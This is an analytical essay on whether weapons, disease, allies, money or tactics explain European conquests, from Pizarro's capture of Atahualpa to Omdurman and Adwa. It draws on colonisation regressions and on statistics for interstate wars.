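Peru is a better case for Hoffman. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 167 men and no native allies. He invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting in Cajamarca, ambushed his bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 men and captured him. Atahualpa paid a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, but Pizarro executed him in 1533. Hoffman credits the victory mostly to swords and lances, which Pizarro's horsemen used to scatter and cut down the Inca foot soldiers. Experience also helped, since more than half of the Spaniards had probably fought Native Americans before.

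Surprise must explain part of the result, because an escort on its way to a meeting is less ready to fight than an army drawn up for battle. Politics also played a part. The Incas had just fought a civil war, and their empire was so centralised that whoever held the emperor could give orders to everyone else. An epidemic had killed the previous emperor and helped to start that war. Many accounts identify it as smallpox, but the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, whose work Hoffman uses, thinks smallpox probably did not reach the Incas before Pizarro did. Disease may still have weakened the empire, but there is less evidence of this than in Mexico.

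The later fighting is more informative, because by then the Incas knew what they faced. When they rebelled in 1536, an army of more than 100,000 besieged Cuzco for a year, but 190 Spaniards held it with the help of native allies. Spanish horses and steel were far less useful in mountain gorges than on open ground, and Inca troops destroyed several Spanish relief columns by trapping them there and rolling boulders down on them. An independent Inca state survived in the forested hills of Vilcabamba until 1572.

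### How many people died in the Americas

Nobody counted the population of the Americas before Columbus arrived, and modern estimates range from under 10 million to over 100 million. Estimates of the loss vary accordingly, but a common one is a fall of about 90 percent over the first century or so. Hoffman cites a somewhat firmer figure for the 1570s, when 8 to 10 million Native Americans lived in Spanish America alongside about 150,000 people of Spanish ancestry. The native population had therefore fallen by 50 to 60 percent if the same territory had 20 million inhabitants in 1492, and by at least 80 percent if it had 50 million.

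Epidemics killed enormous numbers of people, but Livi-Bacci's analysis suggests that they could not have kept the population down by themselves. A new disease kills the largest share of people in its first outbreak. The survivors are immune, so later outbreaks kill a smaller share, and the population can grow between outbreaks.

A hypothetical population of 1,000 loses 400 people to smallpox. The disease returns every 20 years and kills a fifth of the population each time, mostly people born since the last outbreak. If births exceed other deaths by 1.5 percent a year, the population grows by about 35 percent between outbreaks, more than enough to replace those killed in each later one. After a century and five further outbreaks, about 870 people are alive, compared with about 200 if births only equal other deaths.

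According to Livi-Bacci, the conquest prevented Native American populations from recovering. People fled the fighting. The conquerors forced survivors to work for them, often far from home, where they could not feed their families, and drew women into their own households, often as sexual partners. Native Americans therefore had fewer children. Hoffman concludes that conquest caused much of the decline, but this does not mean that soldiers killed most of those who died. Hunger and forced labour can also make an infection more deadly, so deaths from disease and violence overlap, and any exact division between them would be arbitrary.

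Deaths from disease after a conquest cannot have caused it. Cortés benefited from one epidemic, which struck months before his siege. The depopulation of the following century helps explain why Spanish rule lasted, but not why the Aztec and Inca empires fell.

### The Portuguese and Dutch in Asia and Africa

The Portuguese won their first victories in the Indian Ocean without any advantage in immunity, and chroniclers made those victories sound miraculous. At Cochin, on the south-west coast of India, about a hundred Portuguese supposedly held off 80,000 men from Calicut in 1504. In *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, the historian Roger Lee de Jesus (2021) puts the attackers at 5,000 at most. He counts about 130 Portuguese defenders, plus the small army of their ally, the ruler of Cochin. Even without the allies, that is fewer than 40 attackers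 for each defender, rather than 800. The defenders used rivers and swamps to force the attackers into narrow crossings, where guns could stop them, and an epidemic later struck the Calicut army. The very large, round numbers for Inca armies may deserve the same suspicion as the chroniclers' figures for Cochin.

Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese governor from 1509 to 1515, captured Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, all ports that he could attack from the sea. At Malacca, according to Hoffman, the defenders outnumbered his men by nearly twenty to one, and his troops turned back war elephants with their pikes. But the sultan also had plenty of cannon, as Sharman notes in the Philobiblon extracts, so gunpowder alone cannot explain the Portuguese victory. The Portuguese then built a fortress there, which in 1568 withstood a force ten times as large as the garrison and its allies.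 Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), who defend the military revolution thesis, single out the artillery fortress as the one European asset that worked everywhere.

Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. His scaling ladders broke under the weight of his men, and de Jesus adds that his officers lost control of the assault. De Jesus sees the defeat as evidence of how much the Portuguese depended on naval power.

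De Jesus also describes a battle that counts against Sharman. In 1512 the Sultan of Bijapur's forces held a fort near Goa, and Albuquerque's naval guns could not breach it. He advanced across the fields with mixed blocks of pikemen and arquebusiers (soldiers with early muskets), a system he had adopted under the influence of veterans of the Italian wars. The enemy, who also had firearms and cannon, retreated and gave up the fort. European infantry tactics had therefore reached Asia and worked there at least once. But the Portuguese abandoned the system after Albuquerque's death in 1515 and revived it only in the 1540s, so it cannot explain much of their empire.

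By the 1540s the opponents of the Portuguese had far more guns. One Portuguese official complained in 1546 that kingdoms around Cochin had over 130 cannon bearing the Portuguese royal arms. The following year Governor João de Castro landed near Broach with about 1,800 men and met the sultan of Gujarat, who had about 5,000 men, field artillery and elephants. Castro would not move away from his boats and the sultan would not fight near the river, so they never fought. Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus, in *Moving Beyond the Military Revolution*, conclude that the Portuguese case gives little support to the idea of Western military exceptionalism. They stress that the Portuguese used diplomacy everywhere to divide local powers and used those powers' quarrels to rule.

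Inland, the Portuguese sometimes lost even to enemies with much simpler weapons. They attacked the kingdom of Kandy, in the highlands of Sri Lanka, in 1594, 1630 and 1638. Each time the Kandyans destroyed the invading force and killed its commander. They fought with bows and spears, avoided frontal attacks, and used the mountains and forests to ambush the Portuguese and cut their supply lines. In southern Africa, the Rozvi ruler Changamire Dombo drove the Portuguese off the Zimbabwe plateau in the 1690s.

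Cases like Kandy best support Sharman's argument, because the side with better weapons still lost. Hoffman can treat Kandy as another exception, like Ndongo or the parts of Africa that disease protected. But the more such exceptions he allows, the more his explanation depends on terrain, climate and local politics.

Sharman infers from such cases that Europe's opponents often did better by fighting in their own way than by copying European methods. Oman is a counterexample. The Omanis took Muscat from the Portuguese in 1650 and then combined trade with naval force much as the Portuguese had. In 1698 they captured Mombasa, in East Africa, despite its European-style fortifications, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*.

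The Dutch lost Taiwan to an army with good artillery. Zheng Chenggong, a Chinese commander loyal to the fallen Ming dynasty, landed there in 1661 with about 25,000 men and besieged the Dutch East India Company's main fort. A garrison of little more than a thousand held out for nine months. A relief fleet failed to break the siege, a deserter advised Zheng which outlying redoubt to attack, and the Dutch surrendered in February 1662. The siege supports Sharman's claim that Europeans could not resist a determined Asian power on land, but the garrison's long resistance supports Hoffman's point about forts.

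### The East India Company in India

India after 1757 is the hardest case for Sharman. A European company conquered populous states whose people had guns and the same immunity to disease as Europeans, and the conquest began before the Industrial Revolution had changed warfare. Bengal alone had more inhabitants than Britain in 1750. According to StrategyPage's review, *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, Sharman is convincing on most points but does not properly explain British success in India.

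Much of the East India Company's rise in India fits the argument that allies and local politics mattered more than military superiority. The Mughal Empire was already breaking up into regional states, and its most dangerous military enemies had been Persians and Afghans. At Plassey in 1757, the Company's commander Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, some two-thirds of them Indian, against roughly 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Clive had plotted with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's generals, who kept his troops out of the fighting and took the throne afterwards. Indian bankers also gave the Company plenty of credit.

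Plassey is therefore poor evidence for British military superiority, but the battle of Buxar in 1764 is stronger evidence. The Company's force of about 7,000 men, most of them Indian, defeated a much larger army under the former ruler of Bengal and his allies, and there was no betrayal on the same scale. The Company's Indian infantrymen, called sepoys, had trained in European drill, so they could fire steady volleys and keep formation under attack. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

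The taxes paid for more sepoys, who conquered more land to tax. By the 1790s the Company had more revenue than any other power in India. Mysore, in the south, had good artillery and drilled infantry under Haidar Ali and his son Tipu Sultan, and in 1780 its army destroyed a Company force of several thousand men at Pollilur. The Company still conquered Mysore in 1799, because it had more money, command of the sea and Indian allies, including the ruler of Hyderabad.

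Hoffman defines gunpowder technology broadly enough that drilled sepoys count as evidence of its power. Sharman can answer that the soldiers, the taxes and much of the borrowed money were Indian, and that Mysore learned to drill its own infantry. To win the argument, each would have to show that the factor he emphasizes, drill for Hoffman and Bengal's revenue for Sharman, would have been enough to conquer India without the other.

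The battles suggest that the Company needed both political intrigue and military superiority. It gained its foothold in Bengal largely through a conspiracy and kept it at Buxar with better infantry. Bengal's money then let it keep winning after some rivals had matched its training. Sharman says only that Europeans lacked a general superiority on land until the late 1700s, so the later wars against Mysore are consistent with his claim. Buxar is harder to reconcile with it, because the Company won that battle in 1764 with muskets and smoothbore cannon, decades before steamships and rapid-firing guns.

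## Statistical tests of who was colonised and who won wars

Researchers cannot separate the effect of weapons from that of money, allies or disease by studying a single conquest, such as the East India Company's, because all of these were at work at once. One way around this is to compare many countries or wars and test whether the less advanced side lost more often when other circumstances were similar.

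### Which countries Europeans colonised

For their working paper *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein collected data on 111 non-European countries with more than half a million people. These countries hold about 95 percent of the population outside Europe. Western European powers colonised 92 of them between 1463 and 1937. The data include countries that submitted without a fight, so they avoid the selection effect that distorts lists of wars.

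The three economists suspected that Europeans would find it hardest to subdue the societies that most resembled their own in 1500, because those societies had organised states and armies with up-to-date equipment. They measured resemblance by the number of centuries since people in the territory came to depend on farming, an index of state history from 1 to 1500 CE, and an index of the technology in use in 1500. The state history index is higher if a state existed for longer, covered more of the territory and was locally run.

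They also included five variables for geography and disease. The first two are the country's distance from the equator and its sailing distance from Camaret-sur-Mer, a port at the north-western tip of France, by the routes ships used before the Suez and Panama canals. Two more record whether Europeans had to travel overland to reach the country, and how far. The last measures how well the local environment suits malaria.

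To see which countries Europeans colonised, they used a logit regression, the standard method for outcomes that either happen or do not:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a₈x₈

Here p is the probability that Europeans colonised the country, the x's are the eight variables and the a's are the coefficients to estimate. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The coefficient on farming is −0.035, so each extra century of farming multiplies the odds by e^−0.035, or about 0.97. If a country had a 90 percent chance of colonisation, or odds of 9 to 1, and its people had begun farming 3,000 years earlier with nothing else different, the odds would fall to about 3 to 1 and the chance to 76 percent.

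State history and technology also lower the odds when each is the only development measure in the regression, but the estimates are much less certain. The technology coefficient is −2.2 with a standard error of 1.2, so the data are compatible with a very large effect or with none. When all three measures are included, only farming stays statistically significant, and the technology coefficient turns positive. This is common when measures overlap. Places with a long history of farming usually had old states and advanced technology too, and 111 countries are too few to show which of the three mattered.

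A second regression models the logarithm of the year colonisation began in the 92 colonised countries, and technology is the strongest of its three measures. Around the average date, about 1770, a country that scored 0.2 higher on the 0-to-1 technology index was colonised by Europeans nearly fifty years later than one with the same geography and disease. Malaria also delayed colonisation, by about a century for every ten points on a scale that reaches 32. But it did not significantly change a country's chance of eventually being colonised, which fits the history of tropical Africa.

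The simple averages show a similar pattern. Countries that Europeans colonised before 1842 average 0.23 on the technology index, those they colonised later 0.41, and those they never colonised 0.64. People in the never-colonised countries had been farming for about 7,000 years on average, compared with about 3,000 in those colonised before 1842.

The next table compares how well different sets of variables fit the data. R² is the share of the variation in dates that a model accounts for. Pseudo R² is a rough equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes. It measures how much better a model fits than one that gives every country the same 83 percent chance.

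| Variables in the model | Whether colonised (pseudo R²) | When colonised (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Development, geography and disease | 0.564 | 0.465 |
| Geography and disease only | 0.509 | 0.342 |
| Development only | 0.247 | 0.221 |

Ertan and colleagues credit development with about a quarter of the variation in whether countries were colonised, and geography and disease with roughly another quarter. They count the variation that either set of variables could explain as development's. If geography and disease are counted first, they explain 0.509 of the variation and development adds only 0.055, for the same total of 0.564. Development adds more, about 0.12, when explaining the timing of colonisation. So a country's distance from France and from the equator is a better guide to whether Europeans colonised it than its level of development in 1500.

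Part of the pattern reflects the cost of getting soldiers to a place. A given distance over land reduced the odds of colonisation 11 to 16 times as much as the same distance by sea, which is close to some estimates of the ratio of land to sea transport costs before railways. Latitude is harder to interpret. Ertan and colleagues suggest that Europeans wanted tropical land for crops such as sugar, but they included latitude without a firm theory of what it stood for.

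The published version, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016), gives more support to development as an explanation. It reports that the effect of development holds across different samples of countries and different measures of development, whereas the effects of distance, disease and latitude depend more on which countries are included. The effect of development also holds after a correction for studying colonisation dates only among countries that Europeans colonised. These results are compatible with the working paper's figures, because an effect can be reliable without being large.

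### What the technology index measures

The technology index comes from Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010), who wanted to know whether ancient technology predicts modern wealth. They recorded which of 24 technologies people were using in each territory around 1500, before Europeans brought their own. The technologies fall into five sectors, and each sector has equal weight:

T = (1/5) Σₛ Aₛ

where Aₛ is the share of the technologies in sector *s* that the territory had. Agriculture is an exception, because it has a single scale that runs from hunting and gathering through herding and hand cultivation to the plough. The military sector has eight items: a standing army, cavalry, firearms, muskets, field artillery, ships fit for war, heavy naval guns, and very large warships with more than 180 guns.

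Weapons count for little in the index because the weights are equal. The military sector makes up a fifth of the index, so each military item adds 0.025, while the two industry items, iron and steel, add 0.1 each. Acquiring muskets, field artillery and heavy naval guns would therefore raise a territory's score by less than learning to make steel. The index is a fair summary of general technology, but a regression that uses it cannot show that guns kept Europeans out.

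The averages in Comin and colleagues' technology index bear on the dispute between Hoffman and Sharman. Western Europe scores 0.94, China 0.88, and both India and the Middle East 0.70. The Americas average 0.14. Comin and colleagues consider the gap between Europe and China minor compared with the gap between these old civilisations and most of the rest of the world. The scores support Sharman's view that Europeans had no large general lead over the main Asian powers at the start of their expansion. They also agree with the usual view that Europeans had an enormous lead over the peoples of the Americas. However, the index records only whether people used a technology, so it cannot show whether one side's cannon were better than the other's.

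The coders inferred some entries. If a country had heavily armed warships, they assumed that it also had muskets and field artillery, as they did for Portugal and Germany. Where several cultures lived within one modern border, they used the most advanced one to represent the whole country. The Aztecs and their predecessors represent Mexico, for example, although hunting and gathering peoples lived in the north and the Spaniards took much longer to subdue them.

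### Why the colonisation regressions prove less than they seem to

Modern borders cause a more serious problem, since many of them did not exist until Europeans drew them. Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua count as three countries that Spain colonised in 1524, but they were part of one wave of conquest, so treating them as separate evidence makes the results look more certain than they are. British India also appears partly as Bangladesh (colonised in 1757) and Pakistan (1849), but those separate dates do reflect the East India Company's gradual advance.

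Another problem is that only 19 countries escaped colonisation, and almost half of those lost their independence to other powers. Ertan and colleagues count only rule by western European overseas powers, so the 19 include seven countries that were part of the Russian Empire, among them Georgia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, as well as Taiwan and Korea, which Japan ruled. The former Russian territories are also far from the equator and mostly deep inland, so some of the apparent protection from latitude and distance may reflect earlier Russian conquest. Leaving these countries out lowers the full model's pseudo R² from 0.564 to 0.498, though the main results stay broadly the same.

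Five other countries affect the result even more. Iraq, Syria, Lebanon, Israel and Jordan include some of the oldest farming land in the world, but Britain and France took them over after the Ottoman Empire collapsed. Without them, the pseudo R² for development alone rises from 0.247 to 0.451. Leaving them out is defensible, because the Ottomans had kept Europeans away for centuries, but a figure that nearly doubles when 5 of 111 countries are removed is weak evidence either way.

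The biggest difficulty is that development is a proxy for many things besides weapons. A society with a long history of farming and states tended to have more people, tax collectors, written records and experienced officials, as well as the longer exposure to disease that Diamond describes. The regressions control for malaria but not for smallpox or measles. In the Americas, low technology and vulnerability to those diseases went together, so a regression can attribute the effects of one to the other.

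Comparing only Asian and African countries removes much of this problem, since most people there had some exposure to the same diseases. For these 81 countries, the pattern of who was colonised looks much the same as in the whole sample, but the pattern of timing is weaker. Among the 62 that Europeans colonised, the three development measures on their own account for only 6.8 percent of the variation in colonisation dates, compared with 22 percent worldwide. Much of the worldwide result on timing must therefore come from the contrast between the Americas, which fell early, and the Old World, which mostly fell late. That contrast has at least three explanations (weapons, epidemics, and the direction of the winds and sea routes), and the regressions cannot be used to distinguish between weapons and epidemics.

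### Who won 103 wars between states

For wars between recognised states after 1816, researchers can compare the weapons directly. Hariri and Wingender took 103 interstate wars and checked whether the state that started each war had adopted more of their listed weapon types than its target had, one year before the fighting began. When several states fought on one side from the start, the best-armed of them stands for that side. They then estimate

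W = α + βA + γM + δD + u

where W is 1 if the initiator won, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if it lost. A is 1 if the initiator was better armed, 0.5 if the two were level and 0 if it was worse armed. M does the same for material resources such as population, steel and military spending. D is 1 if a democracy attacked an autocracy, −1 if an autocracy attacked a democracy and 0 otherwise, and u is an error term.

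When weapons are the only explanatory variable, the intercept α is 0.50 and the coefficient β on superior weapons is 0.39. Initiators with inferior weapons won 50 percent of the time and those with superior weapons won 89 percent, compared with 70 percent for all initiators. Better-armed states also tend to be richer and larger, so β changes when other variables are added.

| Also in the regression | Effect of superior weapons | Effect of superior resources |
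|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.39 | – |
| Resources | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Type of government | 0.34 | – |
| Resources and type of government | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Both, and weapons adopted during the war | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Resources and type of government together account for more than two-fifths of the original 39-percentage-point difference. The remaining 22 points would still matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to fight, but the standard error is 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42. Hariri and Wingender note that weapons have a larger coefficient than resources when those two are the only explanations. Adding type of government reverses the order, but the difference is too small in both cases to say which matters more.

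The last row is the hardest to interpret. States that start a war with older weapons have more new ones left to adopt, so adjusting for wartime adoption probably makes an initial lead look more valuable. A winning state may also find it easier to get weapons and credit from abroad, in which case success in the war would be causing the adoption, not the other way round.

For similar reasons, Hariri and Wingender leave the question of causation to later research. States did not get their weapons at random, and they chose their own wars. A badly armed government that attacks anyway usually has another reason for confidence, perhaps surprise, a strong ally or an enemy fighting a civil war. The 50 percent success rate of badly armed attackers is therefore probably higher than a typical badly armed state could expect, which would make weapons look less important than they are. Attackers' habit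 of choosing weak or isolated victims biases the results in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Hariri and Wingender write at one point that initiators win more often "precisely because" they tend to have better weapons, but their regressions cannot establish that.

Reiter, Stam and Horowitz found many coding errors in the Correlates of War list, the source of the 103 wars, and built a corrected version (*A deeper look at interstate war data*, 2016). With so few wars, a few wrong outcomes could change a coefficient by several points. The arms data have also changed since 2025. The journal article, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31 weapon types instead of 29 and includes ballistic missiles.

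Other studies of wars between states broadly agree. Henderson and Bayer, in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013), compared wealth, democracy and relative military capability, and found that capability was the strongest and most consistent predictor of victory. They also found that the apparent advantage of democracies depended on whether they classified one country, Israel, as a Western democracy. Other statistics based on so few wars may be similarly sensitive to how a single country is classified.

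Most colonial wars fall outside these samples, so the 89 percent success rate says nothing directly about how well machine guns worked in them.

### How armies use their weapons

A list of weapons doesn't show how well soldiers use them. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) describes how the political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted theories of victory by whether they emphasise numbers, technology, or "force employment", meaning the doctrine and tactics an army uses. In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle argues that force employment is central to modern war and has become more important since 1900.

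Biddle's explanation is that modern firepower kills almost anyone the enemy can see. By 1918 European armies had worked out how to survive it. Attackers spread out and moved from cover to cover in small groups, some firing to keep the defenders' heads down while others advanced. Defenders hid, arranged their positions in depth and kept reserves behind the front. Biddle calls this the modern system. It is difficult to learn because it requires close cooperation between infantry, tanks and artillery, and junior leaders who can act on their own. Some governments also avoid it because officers who can think for themselves might organise a coup.

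An invented example shows why tactics could matter more as weapons improve. Suppose 1,000 men attack a position whose guns hit 10 percent of the soldiers exposed to them. If everyone walks upright across open ground, 100 are hit. If good tactics keep nine-tenths of the men out of sight at any time, 10 are hit. If the guns hit 50 percent instead, the unskilled force loses 500 men and the skilled one loses 50. Tactics therefore save 90 men from the old guns and 450 from the new ones. For this reason, Biddle expects new weapons to widen the gap between armies that have mastered the modern system and those that have not. When both sides have mastered it, he expects results to change little over time.

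Biddle's evidence combines three battles with statistics and computer simulations. In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British lines in France with numbers and weapons not much better than those of earlier offensives that had failed. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks than the Germans and overwhelming air power, but could not break through a deep, well-prepared defence. The third case is the Gulf War of 1991, which many people took as proof that advanced technology had transformed war. Biddle attributes the very low American losses to the combination of advanced weapons and Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions and a failure to post lookouts. In simulations of one tank battle from that war, correcting the Iraqi mistakes made American losses much higher.

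These cases are good evidence that superior equipment is not enough against a skilled enemy. They are weaker evidence that skill matters more than equipment in general, because three battles are too few to estimate the average effect of either. Kugler's review of *Military Power* (2005) describes a more modest claim, that force employment matters as much as numbers and technology. Biddle also considers only conventional warfare, leaving out guerrilla and nuclear conflict, as another reviewer points out, so his argument does not cover the ambushes that destroyed Portuguese armies in Kandy.

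Biddle's theory is consistent with the results from the 103 wars. If better weapons do most damage to armies that cannot protect themselves from them, better-armed states should win most of their wars, as they do, and still fail against the few opponents who know how to take cover. But states that can afford new rifles and artillery early often also have educated recruits and professional officers. Hariri and Wingender do not measure tactics, so if Biddle is right, some of the 22 points still attributed to weapons may be due to training.

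### Horses and the steppe

For much of Eurasian history, nomadic herders from the steppe repeatedly defeated larger and richer farming societies. This contradicts the assumption behind the colonisation regressions that a society with older states and better general technology could defend itself better.

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, studied where military technology came from over almost 10,000 years before industrialisation. They chose 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres across, and recorded which political communities held each area at the start of every century. This gave them 373 communities, from independent villages to empires. They recorded whether each community had each of 46 items, which they grouped into metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications. They then combined these into a score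 and tested what predicted a rise in it.

One of the theories they tested is that more people produce more inventions, and that every existing invention makes further ones easier. In symbols,

dT/dt = kNT

where T is the level of technology, N the world's population and k a constant. If the population doubles, technology grows twice as fast. They also tested how close each area was to the Silk Routes, the trade network that carried ideas across Eurasia, and whether its people had iron and cavalry. Iron and horses were already part of the combined score, so predicting the score from them would be partly circular. To deal with this, Turchin and colleagues made a second score from projectiles, hand weapons, armour and fortifications alone.

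World population, closeness to the trade routes, iron and horse riding all strongly predicted advances in military technology. An individual state's population, territory and administrative sophistication played no major role. Contact with the places where new weapons were spreading mattered more than the size of the state.

Some of these results are easier to trust than others. World population is a single number for each century and grew over most of the period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that increased over time. The trade routes ran close to the steppe where mounted warfare began, so the effect of trade is hard to separate from that of the threat of cavalry. The study also explains only who had advanced weapons and does not test whether they conquered anyone.

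The theory behind the horse result does connect weapons to conquest. Herders on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas learned to ride in battle and combined riding with powerful recurved bows and iron-tipped arrows. During the first millennium BCE and the first millennium CE, this way of fighting spread south to the farming societies along the edge of the steppe. On this view, the threat from poorer herders forced farmers within their reach to develop better armour, crossbows and fortifications and to raise cavalry of their own.

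Herders could hold this lead because their ordinary life supplied most of what a cavalry army needed. They kept horses anyway, and their children learned to ride and shoot for herding and hunting. A farming state had to set aside land for grazing, buy or breed horses, and pay men to train for years. In terms of Hoffman's tournament model, the herders had a much lower cost of raising an army but far less wealth to spend.

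The Mongols took this advantage furthest. They numbered perhaps a million when Genghis Khan united the tribes in 1206, while China had many tens of millions of people. Yet they destroyed the Jin dynasty of northern China by 1234, sacked Baghdad in 1258 and completed the conquest of the Song dynasty in the south in 1279. China should have won according to the index by Comin and colleagues. A herding people with only cavalry, iron, carts and horse transport from the index's list would score about 0.26, compared with China's 0.88 in 1500. Cavalry adds 0.025 to the score, half as much as movable-type printing.

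But cavalry could not take walled cities, and the Song had many, along with rivers, warships and gunpowder weapons. Their resistance lasted more than four decades. The Mongols overcame it by using the skills of people they had already conquered. Chinese sailors and shipbuilders gave them a river fleet, and engineers from the Middle East built the heavy stone-throwing machines that helped break the five-year defence of Xiangyang in 1273. The Mongols' military lead won their first conquests, which gave them the technology of richer societies to use in later ones.

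## Steam, rapid-firing guns and colonial wars from 1800 to decolonisation

Before 1800, Europeans held mostly ports outside the Americas, and their largest inland conquest, in India, relied on Indian soldiers and taxes. Industry gave them ways to travel inland and survive there, and later guns with a far longer range than spears or muskets. They took almost all of Africa in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. But by 1975 the same powers had given up nearly all their colonies, despite having aircraft, tanks and helicopters by then.

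### Steamboats, quinine, cables and railways

Sailing warships could bombard a coast, but they struggled to move up a shallow, winding river against the current. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer that the East India Company sent to China in 1840, drew at most about six feet of water and carried two heavy guns on pivots. In January 1841 it attacked war junks near the mouth of the Pearl River and blew one up with a rocket. It then towed sailing warships towards Canton. The next year steamers towed a larger fleet up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the river. The canal carried Beijing's grain, so the British could threaten the capital's food supply from hundreds of miles away. The Qing government made peace within weeks.

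Quinine helped open tropical Africa to Europeans, as steam had helped open rivers. In 1841 fevers killed more than a quarter of the Europeans on a British expedition up the Niger. In 1854 William Baikie took twelve Europeans up the same river for about four months, gave them quinine every day and brought them all back alive. One small voyage is weak evidence, but death rates among European troops in West Africa also fell steeply later in the century.

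The telegraph let a small garrison react before a revolt spread. When Indian soldiers rebelled at Delhi in May 1857, the British in the Punjab learned of it by telegram, and two days later officers at Lahore disarmed the Indian regiments there. Railways mattered most in deserts, where an army could not move supplies by water or find them along the way. In 1897 Herbert Kitchener, commanding an Anglo-Egyptian army, laid about 230 miles of track across the Nubian Desert to bypass a long bend of the Nile. Trains then carried food, ammunition and disassembled gunboats towards the Sudanese capital, Omdurman.

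### What faster guns changed

The figures below are approximate. The ranges are the distances at which soldiers could expect to hit a group of men, not the furthest a bullet could fly.

| Weapon | Introduced | Shots per minute | Useful range in yards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothbore flintlock musket | Late 1600s | 2–3 | 100 |
| Minié rifle | 1849 | 2–3 | 300–500 |
| Martini-Henry breech-loader | 1871 | 10–12 | 400–600 |
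| Lee-Metford magazine rifle | 1888 | 15–20 | 800 |
| Maxim machine gun | 1884 | 500–600 | 1,000 or more |

Longer range gives a defender more time to fire at a charging attacker, so gains in range and rate of fire multiply. A man running at 200 yards a minute crosses a musket's useful range of 100 yards in half a minute, in which a musketeer can fire once or twice. He needs two minutes to cross 400 yards, and a soldier with a Martini-Henry can fire 20 shots in that time. Crossing a Maxim gun's 1,000 yards takes five minutes, enough for 3,000 rounds at 600 a minute if the gun never jams or runs out of ammunition. From the 1890s, smokeless powder also let defenders see their targets while firing.

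The Battle of Omdurman, on 2 September 1898, shows the gap near its widest. Kitchener had about 25,800 men, some 8,200 of them British and the rest Egyptian and Sudanese, with dozens of Maxim machine guns and artillery on land and on gunboats. About 52,000 Mahdists, followers of the religious movement that had ruled Sudan since 1885, charged his army across an open plain in daylight. Kitchener's army had 48 men killed and 382 wounded. His officers counted about 10,800 Mahdist dead, including wounded men whom his troops had killed, and estimated that around 16,000 others were wounded.

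That is 225 Mahdist deaths for each death in Kitchener's army. Including the wounded, the loss-exchange ratio is 26,800 to 430, or about 62 to 1, although the number of Mahdist wounded was a guess. The Mahdist army was also twice as large, so each man's risk of death is a fairer comparison. About one in five Mahdists died, compared with one in 540 of Kitchener's men, so a Mahdist was over 110 times as likely to be killed.

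These numbers depended on supply and tactics as well as weapons. In 1883 an Egyptian army of about 10,000 under a British officer, William Hicks, marched against the same movement with modern rifles, field guns and machine guns. It ran short of water in unfamiliar country, and the Mahdists surrounded it and killed all but a few hundred men. Fifteen years later Kitchener could bring in supplies by railway and river, and the Mahdists attacked where his guns were most effective.

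### Kabul, Isandlwana and Adwa

In 1842 Afghans destroyed the British garrison of Kabul as it retreated through mountain passes. The British were richer and better drilled, but in the passes they were not better armed. An army from India had easily taken the city in 1839 and put Britain's candidate, Shah Shuja, on the Afghan throne. In 1841 the British cut the subsidies they paid to the Ghilzai tribes, who controlled the passes back to India. A revolt followed, and the garrison could not defend itself, because its compound was badly sited and its food was stored outside. In January 1842 about 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 camp followers set out through the snow for Jalalabad, 90 miles away. Afghans shot at them from the heights with long-barrelled muskets that outranged the British ones. The surgeon William Brydon was the only European to complete the march, though the Afghans took some others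 prisoner and some Indian soldiers straggled in later.

On 22 January 1879, some 20,000 Zulus, most of whom relied on spears, defeated about 1,800 British and African troops with Martini-Henry rifles and two field guns at Isandlwana. The British commander, Lord Chelmsford, had left the camp unfortified and taken about half his column to look for the Zulu army. The defenders spread out in a thin line far in front of the tents, and the Zulus went round both ends. More than 1,300 of the defenders died. That same night, about 150 men with the same rifle held off several thousand Zulus from behind barricades at Rorke's Drift, ten miles away. Riflemen who could fire twelve times a minute were still vulnerable if the enemy could reach them from the side. Chelmsford had learned this by July, when he formed his troops into a hollow square at Ulundi and destroyed the Zulu army with fewer than 20 of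 his own men killed. Britain annexed the country in 1887.

At Adwa in March 1896, by contrast, the Italians lost because the gap in weapons had mostly closed, which left numbers and generalship to decide the battle. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia had bought modern rifles and artillery on a large scale, and brought around 100,000 men against fewer than 18,000. The Italian brigades advanced at night with a poor map, lost touch with one another and fought separately. About 6,000 of their men died, many of them Eritrean. Adwa is therefore weaker evidence against the power of weapons than is often argued.

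Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence in 1896. Britain, by contrast, won the last campaign of its war in Afghanistan, sending a new army to Kabul in the autumn of 1842 and burning the bazaar. The Afghans still got what they wanted, because the army then left and the ruler whom Britain had deposed in 1839 returned to his throne.

### Paul MacDonald's case for local ties

Paul MacDonald, who also compiled the list of 193 colonial war cases, thinks Kabul and Adwa were closer to the normal difficulty of conquest than Omdurman was. His book *Networks of Domination* (2014) argues that distance weakened conquerors, because the best regiments and equipment stayed in Europe and the troops who reached the colonies fought on ground their enemies knew. To make up for this, a conqueror needed local soldiers, guides, money and information. MacDonald argues that the supply of these depended on the conqueror's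 ties to the local elite and on the elite's ties to one another. Conquest is easiest when the conqueror has many ties to the elite and its members have few to each other, because the invader then finds plenty of partners and the defenders cannot organise.

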